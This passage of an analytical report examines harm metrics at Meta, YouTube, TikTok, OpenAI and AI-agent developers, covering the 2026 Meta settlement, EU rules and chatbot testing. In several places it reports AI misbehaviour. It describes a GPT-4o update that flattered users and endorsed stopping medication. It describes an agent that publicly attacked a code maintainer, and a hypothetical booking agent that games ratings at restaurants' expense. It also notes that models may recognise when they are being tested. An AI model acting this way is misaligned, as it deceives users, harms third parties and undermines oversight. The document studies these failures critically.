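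| YouTube, borderline videos | Critics, the press and legislators | Viewing that comes from recommendations | A goal the company set itself | Outlived the scandal; early gains partly reversed |
| Twitter, political tweets | An internal team, amid public complaints | Amplification and concentration of attention | Advisory | Twitter closed the team in 2022 |
| LinkedIn, A/B tests | Internal researchers | Atkinson index | Monthly review with no stated veto | At least a year; status after 2020 unclear |
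| Twitter, outside audit of 2023 | None with authority over the company | None known | None | Nothing to keep |

How much a metric hurt the company's business distinguishes these cases better than the quality of the audit does. Advertisers bore much of the cost of Facebook's metric. Changes that did well on LinkedIn's metric often raised engagement, and YouTube's watch time had recovered after a similar demotion. None of the companies is known to have kept a metric that caused a large and lasting loss of engagement. This fits the engagement account, although Twitter's metrics disappeared without any evidence that they had driven users away.

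The metrics that lasted also use data that companies already collect in huge quantities, such as impressions, watch time and sessions. A housing ad with 1,000 impressions gives analysts 1,000 observations of who saw it. The cases also support the view that measurement is an obstacle, since companies adopted measures of exposure and distribution but none of later outcomes, such as whether someone missed out on a flat, came to believe a conspiracy theory or lost a career opportunity.

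The Fair Housing Act, which had made housing discrimination illegal since 1968, also helped the case against Facebook's housing ads. Prosecutors didn't have to persuade anyone that the harm was real or invent a duty to prevent it. An auditor who documents hostility in a feed has no comparable law to cite. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) examines 15 civil enforcement actions in areas such as insurance, employment and housing, and finds a disconnect between what researchers study and what enforcers pursue.

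Four companies are too few to show which of these causes matters most, and they are a biased sample. LinkedIn's method is public because its own employees wrote about it, and the 70% figure is public because YouTube chose to announce it. A company that tried a harm metric and dropped it after a bad quarter would have little reason to publish a paper. A company worried about lawsuits may also add a metric after an internal audit and tell nobody, so the sample could miss successes as well as failures. European rules require the largest platforms to publish their audit results, flattering or not, which may eventually provide a fairer sample.

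## Whether regulators and courts can make harm metrics count

A court or regulator can order a company to measure a harm that its own teams have no reason to study. The order protects users only if the results reach the people who approve launches and give them a reason to reject a product. Otherwise the company can file its report every year and go on testing products as before. Prosecutors avoided this in the case over Facebook's housing ads by setting numerical targets with deadlines. Newer court orders and laws, many of them about harm to teenagers, cover far more of what people see, but their measurement requirements are much less exact.

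### What Meta agreed to in August 2026

Meta agreed to settle with 51 attorneys general on 26 August 2026, eight days after the trial in Oakland began. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) says the states' joint investigation of Instagram began in November 2021, almost five years earlier. A platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year would have completed nearly 50,000 in that time.

The agreement is a consent judgment, a court order whose terms the two sides negotiate. Once the court approves it, the states can go back to the judge if Meta breaks it. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

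Most of the terms in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) change the design of Instagram and Facebook. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and hold back notifications at night and during school hours. According to Platformer, about 0.2% of teenagers used the prompts to take a break when they had to opt in, and the prompts will now appear by default after every 15 minutes.

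Meta had rejected several of these changes or made them optional, sometimes after weighing them against engagement. The judgment takes those decisions away from the company, so it can no longer reverse the changes if sessions fall. But a fixed list covers only the features the lawyers knew about when they wrote it. A new ranking formula that raised bullying by 4% would break none of these design rules. *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, a statement from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, points out that the agreement leaves the algorithmic feed largely untouched. Meta only has to offer teenagers a chronological feed and remind them of it four times a year.

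### A duty to measure, without a target

Other clauses come closer to requiring a harm metric. Meta must regularly evaluate how often teenagers see inappropriate content or have harmful experiences, and act to reduce both. In its announcement, Meta describes the evaluations as part of work it will "continue" and says it will draw on research and expert input.

The agreement's clauses on exposure don't specify how low it has to go. Other parts do include numbers, such as accuracy thresholds for estimating users' ages (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

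| What Meta must do | Figure it must meet |
|---|---|
| Limit teenagers' daily use by default | Two hours |
| Respond to teenagers' reports of harmful content | 90% within six hours |
| Tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart | Accuracy thresholds, within a year |
| Reduce teenagers' exposure to harmful experiences | None in the clauses on exposure |

The target for reports covers only speed. If teenagers file 1,000 reports in a day, Meta has to respond to 900 of them within six hours, but it could meet that target by telling every teenager that the post they reported breaks no rule. The target also leaves out anyone who had a bad experience and didn't report it.

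Without a target, it may be hard to tell whether Meta has reduced exposure at all. Suppose 13% of young teenagers say they received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, and a year later 12.7% do. If 30,000 young teenagers answer each survey, chance alone can produce a difference of half a percentage point. Meta would have done its evaluation and could list the steps it took, but the results wouldn't show whether those steps had worked.

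The daily time limit will also change the figures by itself. Suppose a teenager sees 600 posts a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, or 4.2 harmful posts a week. If the limit cuts the total to 300 posts a day, the teenager sees 2.1 harmful posts a week, while the share of harmful views stays at 0.1%. If Meta then launched a ranking change that raised the share to 0.15%, the teenager would see about 3.2 harmful posts a week, still fewer than before the settlement. Comparing harmful posts per teenager with the old level would hide the damage from the launch, while measuring only the share of views would hide the benefit of the time limit, so someone has to choose a measure or require both.

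### The auditor

That decision may fall to an independent auditor, who will establish or approve the metrics for judging how Meta carries out the agreement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that these metrics should test whether the changes work as well as whether Meta has made them. An auditor who checks only that the time limit exists would give Meta the top rating even if most teenagers got around the limit with a second account.

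Meta and a committee drawn from up to six attorney general's offices must agree on the auditor. According to Bansal and Hendrix, the auditor can see raw data, internal documents and communications, and can question staff. No outside researcher has had nearly as much access. The auditor could, for instance, check teenagers' survey answers against the posts they had seen, or ask for the results of an A/B test Meta ran before a launch.

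The auditor has less power to act on the findings. It can take concerns directly to the states' committee, and Meta must write a corrective-action plan for any "material weakness", but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. Failing to carry out the evaluations would presumably count as a material weakness. It's less clear that a rise in harm would count if Meta had done all the required work. By the time the auditor found the rise, the change that caused it would have been live for months.

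Still, the auditor is a gain for the states. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that Meta whistleblowers and others consider the role a key part of the settlement, though nobody thinks it is perfect.

Much of what the auditor finds will stay confidential. The public will see only redacted summaries, so parents and researchers will have to trust the states to notice problems. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that parents won't be able to judge from the data whether the apps are safe enough for their own children.

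In the discussion *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, put the objection more strongly. He called the settlement a form of industry self-regulation with "no real disclosure of harm". He was speaking the day after the announcement and said he had spent only an hour on the settlement. His point about disclosure holds up better than his complaint that he saw no monitoring of internal data, which doesn't fit the auditor's access to raw data.

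Arturo Béjar, who had testified at the trial, wanted "effectiveness obligations", meaning a duty to produce results substantially different from those of Meta's earlier safety features. He said that someone independent had to measure the harm as young people experience it. The auditor could in principle do this by requiring a survey like the one Instagram ran in 2021. But if the auditor approved a measure based on Meta's own rules, that measure would leave out most of what worries Béjar.

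Researchers may get another source of data. Platformer reports that Meta agreed to an independent research foundation, which will receive data from users who consent. The foundation will study teenagers' well-being, according to Scientific American. California's summary of the terms doesn't mention the foundation, so this commitment may be less binding than the others. The findings will also depend on which users agree to share their data.

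### What the money rewards

Meta will pay the states $12 billion over ten years. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on equivalent obligations, Meta will owe about $5 billion more and must also cut the default time limit to one hour and extend the night block to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The first payment was due by 26 September 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, but no state gets its share until a court enters that state's judgment. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

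The guaranteed part averages $1.2 billion a year, or about 1.4% of Facebook's 2020 revenue, and revenue has grown a lot since. The terms of the payments matter more here than their size, because Meta owes the same amount whether teenagers' exposure to harm halves or doubles, and the extra $5 billion depends on its competitors. The payments may deter companies that expect to be sued for similar conduct, but they give people reviewing a Meta launch in 2027 no direct reason to reject a harmful change. A fee that rose with measured exposure would give them one, although it would also give Meta a reason to dispute the measurements.

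Critics have objected to other gaps. *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (Center for Digital Democracy, 2026) argues that Meta will keep selling young people's attention to advertisers. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) that the company should have had to turn off teenagers' recommendation algorithms by default. By contrast, the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that age checks would threaten all users' privacy and that the limits would restrict what children can read and say. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) argues that a settlement is a compromise and rarely satisfies advocacy groups.

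The limits on use last only five years, or up to ten if the competitors join. Teenagers may also have moved to other apps by then. If they have, the auditor will measure less harm on Instagram, even though the teenagers may be no better off.

### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

Two juries had already ruled against Meta in March 2026. One, in Los Angeles, found Meta and Google negligent in designing products that contributed to a girl's mental health problems and awarded her $6 million. Meta's share was $4.2 million, according to Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026).

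Damages pay for past harm and don't require a company to measure anything. They could still affect launches if enough other plaintiffs win. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and about 4,000 verdicts of the same size would cost Meta as much as its settlement with the 51 attorneys general. Many plaintiffs will probably lose or settle for less. But unlike the fixed payments to the states, the cost of damages would grow with the number of people who could show that a product had hurt them.

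In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and ordered it to pay $375 million, or $5,000 for each violation. A judge also ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance similar to air pollution, the same comparison Facebook had used for prevalence. In August, the judge added $567 million for a fund to repair the harm.

Regulators often control pollution by limiting its measured concentration, but public accounts of the New Mexico order describe no similar limit on harm. Gioino reports that the state won safeguards against adults who target children in private messages and a ban on sexualised chatbot conversations with minors. Neither requires Meta to measure how often children come to harm. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considers the protections stronger than the national settlement's, but Swift reports that New Mexico could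 not get the kind of compliance powers that the other states negotiated. Of the three American outcomes, only the settlement is known to require regular measurement of harm.

### Orders that could reach the launch decision

*Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviews nearly 100 settlements and court orders in fields such as privacy, tobacco, opioids and policing. It recommends that courts require companies to measure and report specific harms.

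They start from the legal risk of knowing about a harm, which they write is leading companies to stop investing in internal research. Large verdicts alone would make this worse. A company ordered to measure a harm can't choose to remain ignorant of it, even if it expects a bad result.

They recommend methods such as having an independent body run surveys and keeping a universal holdout, a group of users who get none of the product changes made over a long period. A universal holdout would capture the effect of growth teams' changes, which the holdout in Instagram's 2021 survey did not.

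A universal holdout, a group of users who get none of the changes, could detect harm that single tests miss. Suppose 10% of users see a bullying post each week, and a company launches 20 changes that each raise the number by 0.5%. By the usual sample-size rule, detecting one of those changes takes 5.76 million users in each group. Together the changes raise the number by about 10.5%, which a comparison with the holdout can detect with only about 13,000 users in each group. The comparison wouldn't show which changes were responsible, but a company that had to explain a 10% rise to an auditor would have reason to start checking for bullying before each launch.

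Chapman and colleagues also want courts to look at pay, and recommend that companies stop tying bonuses to metrics that rise with the harm in question. Settlements with four drug makers, Janssen, Teva, Allergan and Mallinckrodt, ended pay linked to the volume of opioids sold. This follows the logic of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of work that is hard to measure. A court could order this change to pay without anyone first agreeing on how to count compulsive use. California's summary of the Meta settlement includes no such term.

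The same review gives reasons to doubt that governance rules will work on their own. Privacy settlements routinely require staff training, but this hasn't led to structural changes. Compliance reports can become formulaic, and independent monitors of American police departments have had uneven results. Chapman and colleagues therefore recommend measurement and oversight only alongside rules about the product itself.

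### What European law requires

The European Union has tried to make this kind of assessment routine. Its Digital Services Act puts special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the duties have no end date.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. The risks include illegal content, threats to elections and fundamental rights, and harm to children or to people's physical and mental well-being. A company must consider how its recommender systems and other design choices contribute to these risks. It must also assess them before releasing any feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

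Under Article 35, the company must then reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changing the service's design or testing and adapting its algorithms. Article 37 requires the company to pay for an independent audit every year. Article 40 lets regulators demand data and an explanation of how the company tests its algorithms, and lets approved researchers apply for data to study the risks. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. On Facebook's 2020 revenue, the maximum fine would have been about $5 billion.

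The duty to assess a feature before release is the part most like a launch-blocking test, and the Commission has used it. In April 2024, TikTok released an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain that let people earn points for watching videos and inviting friends, and exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings over TikTok's failure to assess the risks, especially addiction, before release. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and that August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

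So a missing harm assessment can stop a product. But TikTok Lite's rewards were a new, publicly visible programme, and the Commission acted after they launched. Few of the thousands of changes a platform tests each year would likely count as critical on their own. A new weight for comments in a ranking formula could launch and not be assessed until the next annual report, which would cover it along with everything else.

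### What the published assessments measure

Companies published their first assessments and audits in late 2024. *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (Bernard, 2024) found that Meta based Facebook's report on the list in Article 34, which it divided into seven risks, and added an eighth for deceptive and misleading content. A report in this form can show that a company considered each risk, but it doesn't show which product changes made a risk worse.

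The reports also contain little of the companies' own evidence. Knight-Georgetown Institute researchers compared them with documents from American lawsuits and found that companies meticulously track data on design risks but seldom include it in their assessments. In a second comparison, the institute found that Snap and YouTube had both studied risks from notifications, autoplay and similar features, but their public assessments concentrated on risks from content and other users.

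The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found, for example, that TikTok's assessment mentioned its screen-time tool, but that neither the assessment nor the audit considered whether the tool worked. By Kentucky's account, TikTok had already tested the tool's 60-minute limit for teenagers and seen average use fall by about a minute and a half a day. Article 35 requires effective measures, and readers could have judged the tool's effectiveness better from that figure than from a description of its settings. YouTube's assessment likewise listed tools for limiting use without addressing whether they reduced the risk of addiction in children.

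Companies may remove confidential information from the published versions, so regulators could have seen figures that the public hasn't. That would make the reports more useful for enforcement than they look. Redactions wouldn't explain the gap in TikTok's audit, though, unless the auditor's discussion of the tool was confidential too.

Digital rights groups have asked for similar changes. In its feedback on the first reports, EDRi called for more transparency and more attention to platform design. When the companies published a second set in late 2025, Liberties and EPD, two organisations that work on rights and democracy, examined how far the companies had responded to such criticism and to regulators.

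Outsiders would depend less on these reports if they could get the data themselves. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed in their duties to give researchers access to public data. Molina reported in Courthouse News that stricter access rules were due within days and that the Commission had no legal deadline for a final decision.

### The finding on addictive design

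In February 2026, after a two-year investigation, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law with infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender, and had failed to properly assess how these features could harm users. It said TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

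Much of the debate about harm metrics concerns things that are hard to count, but TikTok already collected both of these figures to measure engagement. The Commission complained that TikTok hadn't treated them as evidence of harm.

The Commission mostly proposed design changes, including disabling infinite scroll and adding stronger screen-time breaks, according to the market-news site AllMind. TikTok rejected the findings and said it would challenge them. If the Commission's reasoning survives, a platform could break the law by leaving an obvious harm metric out of its risk assessment. The platform might be able to fix that by adding a table on night-time use to its annual report. For that figure to affect a launch, the Commission would also have to ask what TikTok does when a new feature increases night-time use.

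## Whether chatbots and agents repeat the pattern

The American court orders and European rules on product design mostly concern social media feeds. Chatbots have since reached hundreds of millions of people. They are easier to test in one way, because a company can put any question to a new model before users see it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that users had rated well but some of its own testers distrusted, and withdrew it within days.

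### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, the company trains the model on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff test many small changes separately and then combine them.

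The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

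A small shift in the weights given to reward signals can change a model's behaviour. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The main signal scores a frank answer at 0.9 and a flattering one at 0.7, while users' ratings score the frank answer at 0.6 and the flattering one at 0.95. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.81 to 0.775. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.78.

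The finished model did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. These users were also more likely to come back every day, according to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The return rate had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

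Some staff who tried the new model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says this testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If so, staff had named the problem before the launch, though it's unclear whether the people who approved the update had read the discussion.

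OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers worked on related issues, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't part of the release process. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out that sycophancy was already against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. A competitor, Anthropic, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

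OpenAI had to choose between good test results and what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users soon shared answers that praised absurd business ideas and, in one case, endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". The restored version was one of those updates.

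The A/B test was a poor check on this mistake because it counted thumbs-up ratings, and training the model partly on such ratings had helped cause the mistake. OpenAI could have tested for flattery separately, without any users. If the old model flattered people in 20% of its answers to questions that invite flattery, and the new model did so in 30%, about 300 questions for each model would be enough to detect the difference by the usual sample-size rule.

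In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, hallucination (stating false things as fact) and personality. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also promised to stop a launch if proxy measures or testers' impressions were bad, even if the A/B test looked good. Taken literally, this second promise would have stopped the April update. But according to Georgetown Law, by July the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

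### Counting signs of distress

At the time of the update, OpenAI's investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company wasn't searching conversations for signs of distress. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Individual cases can't show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened without the chatbot.

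OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious problems in a given week. It also compares an October version of GPT-5, the model that had replaced GPT-4o as the default, with earlier models.

| Type of conversation | Weekly users showing signs of it | Acceptable answers in an automated test, August and October versions | Clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o |
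|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 0.07% | 27%, then 92% | 39% fewer bad answers |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77%, then 91% | 52% fewer |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50%, then 97% | 42% fewer |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million, with some people counted more than once. These figures describe what people write and don't measure the chatbot's effect on them, since someone may arrive in a crisis and get good help. To find out whether a new model makes crises more or less common, OpenAI would have to compare groups of users, and detecting a 5% change in the psychosis figure would take about 9.1 million users in each group. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but OpenAI's usual A/B tests include only a small number of them.

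The company therefore also tests models before release on conversations it has picked for being difficult. In automated grading, the share of unacceptable answers in the category that includes psychosis fell from 73% to 8%. Clinicians found a much smaller improvement, although they were comparing the new model with an older one. The gap may exist because the conversations differed, or because OpenAI uses the same written guides to teach the model how to respond and to grade its responses. A model can then learn to meet the guides' standards better than it meets a psychiatrist's. The clinicians' own standards also varied, and pairs of them reached the same verdict between 71% and 77% of the time.

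OpenAI announced in October that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. According to an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's safety testing, another language model grades the answers by checking whether they break company policy. The announcement doesn't give a score that would stop a release, or mention any release that OpenAI held back because of these tests.

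The tests are also weakest for long conversations, where the harm may be greatest. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life, sued OpenAI, which then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By October it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose team compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o that month, found GPT-5 much better at recognising mental health problems but said it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges.

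OpenAI has continued to publish results. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release* reports that this later model scored higher on internal tests for self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. In 2025, OpenAI described its safety testing in system cards for big launches. Its 2026 list, *Deployment safety*, includes addenda for smaller updates, such as one to GPT-6 Luna in October. OpenAI would now be more likely to publish a record of its tests for an update like the one in April 2025.

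These documents mainly compare each model with the previous one. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios and more consistent in applying limits for users under 18. A model can be safer than its predecessor and still not be safe enough, so this comparison can't replace a fixed safety limit.

In its discussion of alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that finding no failures in a test doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. One reason is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. A feed's ranking formula can't do this, so companies that test chatbots have a measurement problem that social media companies never had.

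*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a 2026 audit of chatbot interfaces, notes that apart from a few reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, there is little clarity about how chatbots behave with hundreds of millions of people. It also cites the Raine family's allegation, in court filings from their lawsuit against OpenAI, that the company's own system card for GPT-5 revealed inadequate testing.

### Usage goals after the scandal

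In the same month that OpenAI published its figures on distress, Turley told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

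OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the result doesn't prove that heavy use caused the problems. It still gives OpenAI a reason to track heavy use separately from daily visits, because a company can gain daily users without anyone using its chatbot for longer. OpenAI itself has written that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked".

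Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o on 13 February, despite protests from users who found its replacement cold. The company said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune put at about 100,000 people. OpenAI was willing to upset these users, but they were a tiny share of its audience. It had made a larger concession in October 2025, when Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let people choose friendlier personalities. That may be reasonable for most adults, but knowing whether it is safe for the people in the table would require testing each personality, including in long conversations.

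### Lawsuits, an inquiry and state laws

Legal pressure can't explain OpenAI's first promise, which the company made in May 2025, days after users had publicly mocked the update and more than three months before the Raine family sued. Such pressure could help explain the figures on distress, because OpenAI was already facing a wrongful-death suit and a federal inquiry when it published them. By the end of November it faced five wrongful-death suits.

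The inquiry came from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies measure and test for harm before and after release, and how they make money from engagement. The orders were part of a study, so they did not require the companies to change any product.

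New York and California went further, with laws on AI companions that took effect in November 2025 and January 2026 respectively. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. California also requires companies to report, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. That number rises if more users are in danger or if the chatbot suggests a helpline more readily, and it doesn't measure whether anyone was safer afterwards. ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line to Adam Raine while also discouraging him from confiding in his family, so his conversations would have added to the count.

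OpenAI's safety work began before the lawsuits. In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave staff a presentation about protecting vulnerable users. The lawsuits may have sped up the work or encouraged the company to publish the results, but the timing doesn't distinguish their effect from that of the April embarrassment. They didn't stop OpenAI from measuring harm, although a simple version of the legal-risk explanation predicts that they would. Once families had sued, OpenAI had little to gain from not knowing, and evidence of improvement could help its defence. Digital Watch reports that OpenAI has denied responsibility for a teenager's death and said that ChatGPT encouraged the user to seek help.

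### What developers measure in agents

*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers published between January 2023 and April 2025 that proposed or used a way of evaluating agents. It found that 83% of the papers measured technical performance, such as accuracy or speed, and 53% measured some aspect of safety or governance. Only 30% considered the people using the agent, and 5% followed results over time.

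Safety came second, which is better than in research on recommenders. But the category covers robustness, legal compliance and explainability as well as harm, so a paper could count without measuring any harm. The percentages also need some caution, because the review reports that 96% of academic and 87% of industry papers measured technical performance, and no mix of the two can average 83%.

Developers of working products test less formally. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in use or on trial. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the 66 people who said why they had built an agent, 80% wanted higher productivity and 12% wanted to reduce risk. The researchers suggest that the benefits of lower risk take longer to confirm, whereas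 a team can time a task straight away.

These teams did have a strong safeguard in human review. About two-thirds of the agents took no more than ten steps before a person intervened, and in many cases the agent proposed an action and an expert approved it. Such review can be stronger than a launch-blocking test because it can stop a single harmful action as well as a bad release. In the survey, 74% of respondents had people check the agent's output, although only 31 answered the question. But the checkers mostly looked for mistakes in the work, and interviewees said they put quality and correctness ahead of security.

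Companies can buy software to monitor the agents they run. According to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), these tools record costs, response times, output quality and, increasingly, each person's use and feedback. All of this information is about the agent or its user.

Outsiders can't see much of what developers find. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents, with 45 items for each.

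| What the developer had made public by the end of 2025 | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results on a capability benchmark | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The researchers looked for eight items on safety and evaluation for each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. These items made up 18% of the index but about 59% of its gaps. A blank doesn't prove that a company did no testing, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. But many developers publish safety results for the underlying language model and not for the agent they built on it. A model that refuses to write a threatening message may still delete the wrong customer's records when it has access to a database.

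### Benchmarks for agents that recommend

Some agents now do the job of a recommender system. A user might ask one to plan a week's holiday within a budget, and it would search, compare options and revise the plan as prices changed. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) counts about 30 papers on such systems in 2024 and about 90 in 2025.

*RecRM-Bench* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven benchmarks, including its own, on five abilities: following instructions, getting facts right, finding relevant items, ranking them and predicting what the user will do. All seven test how well a system predicts user behaviour. The comparison doesn't cover harm to the user or anyone else.

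A benchmark from Meituan, a Chinese app for ordering meals and other local services, is broader than most. It penalises an agent for inventing a shop, which would protect users from one nuisance. But about 97% of its roughly 1.1 million entries concern clicks, orders and rankings. To get full marks for relevance, a recommendation must match the request on points such as price, location and opening hours. If someone who is trying to stop drinking asks for a cheap shop nearby that sells spirits late at night, an agent that finds one gets full marks.

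*Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues at Spotify, 2026) argues that the usual metrics, which mostly measure human engagement, make little sense when a software agent reads the recommendations. It proposes measuring whether the agent met the user's goals and how often the user overruled it. That would remove the incentive to keep people scrolling, but the new metrics would still measure utility to the user, whose goals can conflict with other people's interests.

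### When the person harmed is not the user

A chatbot's advice can hurt people who never use it. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that told employers they could fire workers for reporting harassment. An employer would have had to act on that advice for it to hurt anyone, but Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent can cause harm directly.

Suppose an agent books restaurant tables, and a new version reserves three for each request and cancels two at the last minute. The share of users who get a table they like rises from 90% to 97%, and users rate the agent more highly. If it handles 10,000 requests a night, restaurants hold 20,000 tables for people who never come. The extra bookings that harm restaurants also raise the ratings, so collecting more ratings would only make the new version look better.

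In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, free software for personal agents, offered a change to the code of a popular charting tool. A volunteer who helps maintain the tool turned it down. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice. It was unclear at first how much the agent's anonymous owner had directed it. The volunteer was not a customer of anyone involved, so no satisfaction survey would have reached him.

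One team that spoke to Pan and colleagues had built an agent to help clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. Clinicians use the agent, but if it makes a mistake, their patients may wait longer for care. The team learned of such failures only after they had caused delays or financial losses.

People outside the transaction also have trouble complaining, because they may not know they are dealing with an agent. In the index, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of identifying themselves as AI by default. Six identified themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. Such signatures would let the restaurants in the example at least tell the company how many tables were cancelled.

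A company might be able to measure some of the harm its agent does without outside help. An agent that makes and cancels bookings leaves a record of both, so its developer could compute cancellations per request as easily as completed tasks and use that figure as a guardrail metric. Other damage, such as the effect of a hostile blog post on its target, leaves no such record.

### Which explanation fits

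Team structure is the best explanation for the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had a written rule against the problem, people who noticed it and researchers who studied it, but neither group controlled a test that could stop the launch. The update is weaker evidence that OpenAI knowingly accepted harm in exchange for engagement, because the company had no measure of harm to weigh against the good ratings. Its interest in return rates probably helps explain why it trusted those ratings over its testers' judgement, and its later goal for daily users shows that this interest continued after the scandal.

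Sycophancy can be tested with few questions, so the difficulty of measurement explains little about why companies' evaluations leave it out. It explains much more about the omission of psychosis, emotional reliance and other harms that develop in private over weeks, because language-model companies have the same trouble measuring rare events as social media companies do.

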